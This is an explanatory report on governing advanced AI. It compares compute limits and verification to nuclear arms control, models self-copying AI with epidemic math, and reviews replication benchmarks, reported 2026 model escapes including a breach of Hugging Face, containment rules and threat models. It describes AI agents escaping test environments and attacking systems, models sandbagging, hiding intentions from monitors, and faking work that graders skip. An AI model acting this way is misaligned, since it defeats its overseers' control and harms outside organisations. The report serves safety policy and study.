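With eight chips to a server, 370 chips fill fewer than 50 servers. If each chip and its share of the cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, they draw about half a megawatt, roughly as much as a large office building. They are also much harder to catch by random checks. If 370 of the 100,000 chips at a large site were training a banned model, inspectors who checked 50 would miss them about five times in six. They would have to check about 800 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the violators kept their chips at a site inspectors did not know about, checking the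 declared sites would not find them.

A fixed limit on compute has the same weakness as SALT's limit on launchers, which did not stop either side from putting more warheads on each one. To keep models at the same level of ability, the limit would have to fall as quickly as efficiency rises. If members reviewed an AI treaty every five years, as NPT members do, and efficiency tripled every year, the limit would be 243 times too high by the first review. Lowering it every year would avoid this but would gradually extend the rules from a few giant companies to universities and small firms.

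The trend may not continue so smoothly. If better algorithms help only with more compute, the savings could be smaller for someone with 370 chips. A strict limit might also slow the research that finds those algorithms. Negotiators could also restrict research, but inspectors would find it much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count their chips.

### Chips compared with uranium

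The idea of controlling AI through chips comes largely from controls on uranium and plutonium, the materials needed to build nuclear weapons. The two cases are more alike in some respects than in others.

| | Uranium and nuclear weapons | Chips and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Uranium is radioactive, and inspectors can find tiny traces of it | Chips give off no radiation; large sites use a lot of power, but small ones look like ordinary servers |
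| Supply chain | Many countries have uranium; enriching it is the difficult step | A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them |
| Copying | Every weapon needs its own material | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
| Civilian use | Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent | The same chips can train a medical model or one that designs weapons |

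The supply chain for chips is easier to control than the one for uranium, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Uranium mined in the 1940s is as usable now as it was then, but chips become outdated within several years, so a government that tracked all new ones would soon know where most of the world's computing power was.

The most serious difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so if inspectors find that 25 kilograms are missing, they know that about one bomb's worth is gone. But a single missing copy of a model's weights could become thousands. Sastry and colleagues (2024), who made a detailed case for governing AI through compute, acknowledged this problem, according to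 Hatz. A limit on training might prevent someone from creating a dangerous model, but it would do little about one that had already leaked.

Civilian use also makes an agreement harder to write. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few peaceful uses, so inspectors who find it have good reason to be suspicious. But a cluster of 10,000 AI chips is normal business equipment, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner is doing with it, and the owner would have legitimate reasons to keep that secret.

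### Whether verification is manageable

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined how inspectors had checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with enough preparation, countries could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties to a level that nuclear inspectors had handled successfully. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets. Governments would also have to set up a partial inspection system early, so they could expand it quickly once they had the political will.

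Baker's argument concerns AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. It is strong for today's largest training runs but gets weaker as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls. If the estimate of a threefold fall each year is right, then by the end of three years of preparation a dangerous model would need only one twenty-seventh as many chips, and its training would be harder to detect.

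Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, are more sceptical. They describe how inspectors enforcing the INF Treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a model, but their methods cannot yet show to all experts' satisfaction whether it will cause harm.

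Baker and his critics are partly talking about different kinds of limits. Inspectors do not need to understand a model to check how much compute went into it, just as satellites could count missile silos without revealing where the missiles were aimed. But an agreement that banned particular abilities, such as deceiving people or designing biological weapons, would need the kind of measurement that Fujimoto and Benz say is missing. Compute limits are easier to check because they don't require measuring what a model can do, but for the same reason they may ban a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

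In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. However, the researchers warned that governments could abuse the devices, many of which engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test.

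Verification methods that rely on people may be the most durable. A secret project with 370 chips is hard to detect from its electricity use, but it still needs skilled researchers, any of whom could report it. These methods would become less effective if AI systems took over most of the research.

Finding a violation is also useful only if there is time to respond. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council but cannot force it to stop. If inspectors discovered a 90-day training run on day 80, diplomats would have ten days to persuade the government responsible to stop it. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore need to settle on a response in advance, which could range from sanctions to the kind of sabotage involved in MAIM.

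### Limits on military AI

Much of what people call AI arms control concerns how armed forces use AI, for example in drones that choose their own targets or in systems that advise commanders, not how powerful AI becomes. A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop a company from building superintelligence for commercial use, and a limit on training compute would not affect a small model that steers a drone.

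Fujimoto and Benz are mainly concerned with military use. They cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study of 12 models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes that the models launched against orders. All these models are now old, and a simulated crisis is a poor substitute for a real one. Still, the results are a good reason to keep language models away from decisions about nuclear weapons.

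Military limits are hard to check for a different reason than compute limits. If a treaty allowed armed drones only when a person approves each attack, an inspector could take a drone apart without learning whether its software waits for approval, and the owner could change the software an hour after the inspector left. Hickey (2024), another study that Hatz reviewed, draws on the INF Treaty to argue that inspectors will have something to check if engineers design permitted systems to be distinguishable from banned ones.

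Countries can also reduce the danger without a formal limit. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can verify that the other is complying, but neither has much to gain by breaking the agreement. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal arms control on AI because countries are still working out what they want from it. They recommend starting with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI research, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons.

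### Draft treaties and the Sanders bill

Researchers have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would postpone superintelligence until people had found adequate ways to make it safe, which could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The draft starts from the claim, made in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. It adds that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would raise the question of how governments should respond. No government has adopted the draft, and the paper acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

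In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill with a similar aim on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. People who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. An earlier announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent incidents to justify the plan. In one, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, and the company took nearly two weeks to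 notice.

The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do. This definition is closer to the actual danger than a limit on training compute, but harder to apply. The version in the bill's summary covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Depending on which tasks the agency chose, that might include models already on sale. Developers would also have difficulty knowing in advance whether a new model would break the law, because they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

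The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built anyway. An official who watched a company delete a model's weights could not know whether another copy existed, whereas INF inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching it being cut up.

Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the issue seriously but preferred "a more measured approach", as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without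 an international agreement. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it.

### Appeals at the United Nations and talks with China

On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the United Nations Security Council for international safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said countries must regulate AI as they had regulated the atom.

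The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global bodies. President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not ask for limits either. He argued that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, and he promoted open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. That policy would be hard to combine with non-proliferation, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the council cannot impose limits that either opposes, a problem Baruch had wanted to avoid by removing the veto.

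The two countries have made more progress in direct talks. After a summit in Washington that same week, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They separately agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The White House called the AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides would share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

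These are confidence-building measures and do not limit what either country may build. Nuclear diplomacy started in a similar way. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on the first limits to their long-range missiles nine years later. A similar delay would be very long for AI if it continues to improve at its recent pace.

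Sharing testing methods may also be difficult. Ding (2024), as summarised by Hatz, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple ideas were fairly easy to share, but complex technology required close cooperation and great trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing a thorough test for a dangerous ability carries a similar risk, since explaining how to detect the ability may also reveal how to produce it.

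Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would go well beyond an alert channel. History suggests that such an agreement would take more than good inspection methods. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), another study in Hatz's review, argue that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and saw a shared interest in stopping their spread. The US and Chinese governments would have to see their situation as what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if the other will show it too.

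Trump and Xi both spoke warmly of stable relations when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). To check a compute limit, each government would have to tell the other how many advanced chips it has and where they are. China has little reason to do that while the United States is using export controls to reduce how many chips China has.

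## Pandemics, containment and self-copying AI

Many people who compare AI to a pandemic are thinking of a dangerous model that has already leaked, which limits on training compute would do little about. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* mentioned pandemics only to show how serious the danger was, but others connect AI with disease in three more specific ways, each leading to a different safeguard.

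### Three links between AI and disease

The most literal link between AI and pandemics is that someone could use AI to start one. A model might explain to a person with little training how to make a dangerous virus. The AI does not have to disobey anyone or leave its developer's computers, so the safeguards are to stop models from giving this help and to stop thieves from taking their weights.

Other people compare the AI itself to a pathogen. In their threat model, a system copies its weights to new machines and the copies do the same, so defenders need to block new copies and shut down existing ones. People also compare an AI company to a laboratory that studies deadly viruses, and they want secure facilities because they fear a leak.

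A leak could start a spread, but a safeguard against one danger may do nothing about another. A model that refuses every question about viruses could still copy itself. A perfectly sealed laboratory would be no protection if the company sold access to a model that helps people make viruses.

### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Biologists sort laboratories into four biosafety levels. At level 1, they work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At level 3, used for the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, the ventilation draws air inwards to keep it from drifting out. Level 4, used for viruses such as Ebola, requires sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. The right level depends on how easily a microbe infects people, how ill it makes them and whether doctors can treat the illness.

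In September 2023 Anthropic loosely copied this scheme in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Models with more dangerous abilities needed a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's later rewrite, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time.

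The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses the levels only to describe protections for existing models. The most important level, ASL-3, applies to models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic screens these models' conversations with classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, and makes exceptions for trusted users. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and protects the weights against theft, though since May 2025 the ASL-3 security standard has not covered sophisticated insiders. The company plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use for models that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading weapons specialists.

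ASL-3 takes its name from laboratory safety, but much of it is meant to prevent an actual pandemic. An Ebola laboratory mainly tries to avoid infecting its staff or letting the virus out, while Anthropic's classifiers guard against customers who might use its models to start a pandemic. An AI company earns its money by letting people use its models, whereas no laboratory sells the public access to its Ebola samples.

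The comparison with laboratory containment also fails on timing, because AI developers create a model's abilities during training and discover some of them only afterwards. Biologists can usually find out how dangerous a microbe is before they choose a laboratory for it, and they can handle an unfamiliar virus under stricter containment until they know more. The nearest biological equivalent to training a model is gain-of-function research, in which the experiment itself may produce something more dangerous than the original sample.

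Developers can still be cautious, as Anthropic was in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it. But this works only if someone has already defined the stricter protections. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and would rather have developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, whatever controls they use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly calls for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) continues. It acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

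Enforcement also differs, because a laboratory that does not meet biosafety level 4 cannot work with Ebola, whatever other laboratories do. Since February 2026, Anthropic has not promised to follow its own recommendations for the whole industry unless competitors do. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It does promise to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong protections. This may be a sensible response to competition, but the idea of a race now limits a safeguard borrowed from biology.

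### How many copies defenders would have to stop

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases each case causes. The same number can describe copies of an AI system. Suppose each escaped copy sets up a new one every ten days and runs for 30 days before somebody shuts it down. Then R is 3, and one copy leads to 3, then 9, then 27, reaching about 59,000 in the tenth generation.

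If defenders block a share b of new copies, R falls to R(1 − b). Growth stops when this is below 1, which means that

b > 1 − 1/R

With R = 3, defenders have to block about 67 per cent of new copies. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people need to be immune before a disease stops spreading. Defenders can also find copies sooner, which gives each one less time to reproduce.

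| How long a copy survives on average | R | Share of new copies to block |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6 | 83% |
| 30 days | 3 | 67% |
| 20 days | 2 | 50% |
| 15 days | 1.5 | 33% |

Cutting a copy's survival time from 30 to 15 days halves the share of copying attempts that defenders have to block. If they could find every copy within ten days, they would not have to block any. This is a good argument for spending on detection as well as on barriers.

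If R is only just below 1, the number of copies falls slowly. If copies survive for 15 days and defenders block 40 per cent of new ones, R is 0.9. At a steady rate of shutdowns, 1,000 copies would take almost three years to fall to one. If defenders blocked 80 per cent instead, R would be 0.3 and the fall would take about five months.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a blocked copy stays blocked. A virus that meets an immune person does not look for another way in, but an AI system might. If defenders stop 67 per cent of attempts and the system can try three times to make each copy, about 70 per cent of the copies get through and R is 2.1. To stop growth, defenders would have to block about 87 per cent of attempts. Repeated attempts also leave more traces, which makes the system easier to notice.

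The formula also treats an outbreak as over once the last case ends. Patients recover or die, but a model's weights can stay on a disk for years. If defenders shut down 999 of 1,000 copies and then relaxed, the remaining copy could bring the total above 1,000 again within seven generations at R = 3. Pathogens have occasionally returned from storage too. A strain of influenza that disappeared in the 1950s came back in 1977, probably because of a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. People caused that return, but an AI system might deliberately wait before spreading again.

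The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because copies of an AI need expensive hardware. A virus copies itself using its host's cells, but a copy of a large model may need a server with eight advanced chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, one copy costs about $17,000 a month and 10,000 copies cost about $170 million a month. An AI system would have to earn or steal this money, and defenders could trace the payments. They could also ask cloud companies to check their customers more carefully, which might lower R more than any barrier around the original laboratory.

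A system can avoid paying for computing power by using somebody else's account. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud platform. An agent could also copy only its software and instructions and keep calling a model through a company's service. It would then need hardly any hardware, but the company could cut it off.

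Unlike viruses, which mutate, exact copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a method that detects one copy may detect them all. This gives defenders another advantage that the formula does not include, though it would shrink if the copies retrained or modified themselves.

### Tests of self-replication

Nobody has measured R for an AI system. Researchers have instead studied whether models have the abilities they would need to spread.

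METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how AI agents might spread. In Longterm Wiki's summary, the agents operate without human control, acquire resources, evade shutdown and might grow to the equivalent of millions of people. METR thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of agents. But it gave a specific replication threshold a lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptability, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

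Anthropic made a similar choice in October 2024. Until then, a model's ability to replicate would have automatically triggered stricter protections. The company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that replication at the level it had first considered required ASL-3. Both decisions are defensible, since the general abilities a system needs to survive on its own also matter for other dangers. But they were made when models were much weaker.

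Britain's AI Security Institute built *RepliBench*, the most detailed public test of self-replication. It divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up copies on other computers and keeping them running. Researchers gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups. They found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but the models were improving quickly. Models could already rent cloud computers and take weights out when the security was simple. They had trouble passing banks' and cloud companies' identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

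The institute (UK AISI) tests these parts separately, often with simulated banks and cloud providers. Its results are therefore better evidence that a model can't replicate itself than that it can. A model that can't do a necessary step can't complete the chain, but one that can do every step may still fail to combine them. A model with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four on a single try only about 13 per cent of the time.

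Newer tests have found much higher success rates. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Live in the Future describes a 2026 experiment in which the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent. Critics replied that the target machines in that experiment were poorly protected. Organisations usually protect computers that contain expensive AI chips much better, for example by putting them on separate networks and installing security updates automatically.

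*SOCK* (2025), a replication benchmark with five tasks, gives each model an "R-score" for how well it performs. This is different from R, the number of new copies each copy would produce. A model with a perfect R-score would have an R of zero if it never tried to copy itself, or if no copy survived long enough to make another.

### July and September 2026

The objection about poorly protected targets has looked weaker since July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

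The attack took place around the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach the following week, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). James reported in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (2026) that the agents had been active on the open internet for several days.

California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, that it lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more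 than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests.

The July incident was a laboratory leak, but the evidence does not show an epidemic. OpenAI responded by pausing models in its own research clusters. That would not have stopped any copies running elsewhere. The incident shows that models can get into real companies' systems, one of the harder steps in spreading.

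The second escape was smaller. On 20 September OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI noticed the problem itself this time, so its monitoring had improved, but the model got out even though the company had spent the summer strengthening its barriers.

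### The containment rules that followed

OpenAI changed its rules in stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI now required stronger isolation for any program that a model writes, and it redesigned its networks so that one breach should not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing in which models use tools. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

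Under the August rules, the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An hour is quick for a human team, but with a fast connection it is long enough to copy a large model's weights several times.

Part of the monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write down as they work. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning. OpenAI's monitors also examine the models' actions and internal activity.

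After the September escape, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models access to the live internet during training, a change that Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October. The rules it published on 18 November go further:

- Teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to escape, so that engineers can find weaknesses first.
- If a research model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work automatically and alerts security staff.
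- A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- If that central system fails, frontier research models stop too.

The automatic pause removes the one-hour delay for the most dangerous kind of event. The last rule makes stopping the default, as control rods do in many reactors. OpenAI does not claim its barriers are impossible to breach.

These barriers apply during the research stage. After a safety review, employees can use the model with access to the internet and company systems, and the company may later sell it to the public. Staff at a biosafety laboratory never release a dangerous virus, whatever a review finds. Containment gives an AI company time to study a model, but if the company intends to sell it, the safety review matters at least as much as containment.

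### Surveillance, reporting and early defences

Public health agencies do much of their work before or outside quarantine, the measure people tend to associate with pandemics. They look for unusual cases, require doctors and governments to report them, and vaccinate people before they are exposed. All of these measures have counterparts in AI that would still be useful if a model got past a company's barriers.

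In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of how likely agents inside those companies were to operate without their developers' control. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* resembles a screening programme across several hospitals, which can reveal a shared problem that no single hospital would recognise. According to Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expected such "rogue deployments" to become considerably more robust within months. Periodic studies would have to keep up with that pace. They also cannot find an AI's copy of itself on a rented machine, so cloud companies would have to do some of the surveillance.

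**Incident reporting.** Under international health rules, a government must tell the World Health Organization about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident. Existing rules may also leave gaps in how they cover unreleased models, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, applies to models released to outside users but only in some cases to models inside the company.

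Anyone who reports an outbreak may suffer for it. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 2021, other countries quickly banned flights from the region. An AI company that discloses an escape can expect bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes*. Under the company's November rules, employees can propose incidents for publication, but its own Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. To encourage reporting, aviation regulators have protected people who promptly report their own mistakes. AI regulators could do the same without protecting companies that hide incidents.

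Project Glasswing is the closest thing AI has had to a vaccination campaign. In April 2026 Anthropic decided its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI calls such an opportunity a "defender's window".

The window lasted only about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. It is also uncertain how much the selected organisations gained. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. However, Anthropic gave one of the organisations, Mozilla, an early version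 of Mythos, and Live in the Future reports that Mozilla's AI agents found 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser in a single run.

Patching software can slow a spread as vaccination does, because each copy finds fewer machines to enter. At R = 3, defenders would have to secure about two-thirds of the vulnerable machines to stop the spread from growing if copies chose their targets at random. They would have to secure more if the system looked for unpatched machines. Each patch also fixes only one flaw, while a vaccine usually protects against the whole disease. But a company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day.

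The July attack also exposed a conflict between restricting dangerous help and strengthening defences. According to James, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the records of the break-in, so Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. Attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, as in biology, where vaccine researchers need to study the viruses they want to stop. Exceptions for trusted users, such as those in ASL-3, can reduce the conflict if AI companies approve the users before an emergency. But Hugging Face needed help within hours and could not have known in advance that it would need it.

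## The threat models researchers hold

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers could reasonably blame the models' aims, a poorly isolated test or the pressure to develop models quickly. Each explanation comes from a different threat model and gives governments a different problem to solve.

### How researchers classify the risks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts risks into four areas by who, if anyone, is at fault. In misuse, a person tells an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented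 the harm. The areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides risks into three classes: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts unreliable systems and loss of control together under malfunctions, but the two need different tests. Ordinary testing can find many unreliable systems, whereas a misaligned system might behave well because it recognises the test.

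Two earlier classifications are still useful. In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind sorted threat models by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sorted them by accountability, which separates harm a company failed to foresee from harm it knew about and ignored. A fine may deter a company from ignoring a known danger, but it does less to prevent harm nobody expected.

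The table follows six threat models from cause to harm. The speeds are rough.

| Threat model | Who or what causes it | How harm comes about | Speed | Where people could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal, terrorist or hostile state | A model supplies skills the attacker lacks | Weeks or months of preparation, then a sudden attack | When the attacker seeks access to a model, materials or targets |
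| Misaligned takeover | One or more AI systems | People trust a system that hides its aims, and it later prevents them from correcting it | Perhaps years of ordinary use, then days or hours | Before the system has wide access |
| Mistakes | A system that misjudges its situation | It takes a harmful action that nobody checks | Seconds to days | Before the action takes effect |
| Interacting systems | Many systems and their owners | Each system's reaction provokes a stronger one from the others | Seconds in a market, longer in a military crisis | At the connections between systems |
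| Concentration of power | A company, government or small group | Its AI replaces the people whose cooperation it used to need | Months or years | While the group still needs those people |
| Gradual loss of influence | Nobody in particular | Institutions need people less and come to serve them less | Years or decades | While people still have bargaining power |

### Misuse by people

How much AI helps an attacker depends on the other obstacles the attacker faces. Suppose a terrorist has a 5 per cent chance of learning how to make a biological weapon and, separately, a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials and handling them successfully. The overall chance of success is 1 per cent. If a model raises the chance of learning how from 5 to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises to 10 per cent. The overall chance cannot exceed 20 per cent unless AI also helps with the practical work. The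 *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still find it hard to judge how much these material barriers hold attackers back.

Hackers face fewer material barriers, so better software skills translate more directly into attacks. In one competition cited in the report, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

A developer can refuse to serve a suspicious customer, but if a model's weights are public, people can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them.

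*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want can also serve people who want to do harm. They think the conflict between alignment and preventing misuse is avoidable in principle. For example, a system could follow its user's instructions in most matters but refuse to help with a massacre. Developers would have to make sure that users could not talk it out of refusing.

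### How ordinary training could lead to a takeover

Misalignment can become dangerous without anyone building a hostile machine. The usual account begins with training. Developers cannot measure honesty or usefulness directly, so they reward answers that a person or a computer program rates highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which this kind of feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

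A model can then learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Suppose a coding agent can solve 30 per cent of its tasks, and a faked solution gets full marks unless the grader inspects it closely. The grader closely inspects 80 per cent of the tasks. An agent that always fakes its work scores 20 per cent, and one that always works honestly scores 30 per cent. An agent that can tell which tasks the grader will inspect, and fakes only the others, scores

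0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100% = 44%

Training therefore favours the agent that has learned when cheating works. More inspection helps, but the agent still gains by cheating on any uninspected tasks it can recognise.

Training can teach the wrong aim even when the grader makes no mistakes. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The problem could not have shown up in its training scores, because going to that location and collecting the coin had always earned the same reward.

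In the next step, the model behaves well when people are watching. During tests, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Penalising this behaviour sometimes produces models that hide it better.

A model that performs well gets more responsibility. A company might first let it draft code, then let it change the code that customers use, and later let it manage other AI agents and approve payments. Each step saves money and looks reasonable after months without trouble. A model trusted this much would already have the passwords, so it would not need to find a gap in a network as the invented model in the Friday-night incident did.

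Such a model might use its position to take control because control helps with many different aims. This idea, which researchers call instrumental convergence, also explains why the agent in the shutdown problem disables its switch. A model that pursued high scores, for example, would have a reason to control whoever awards them. It might copy itself or speed up AI research along the way, but this threat model doesn't require either.

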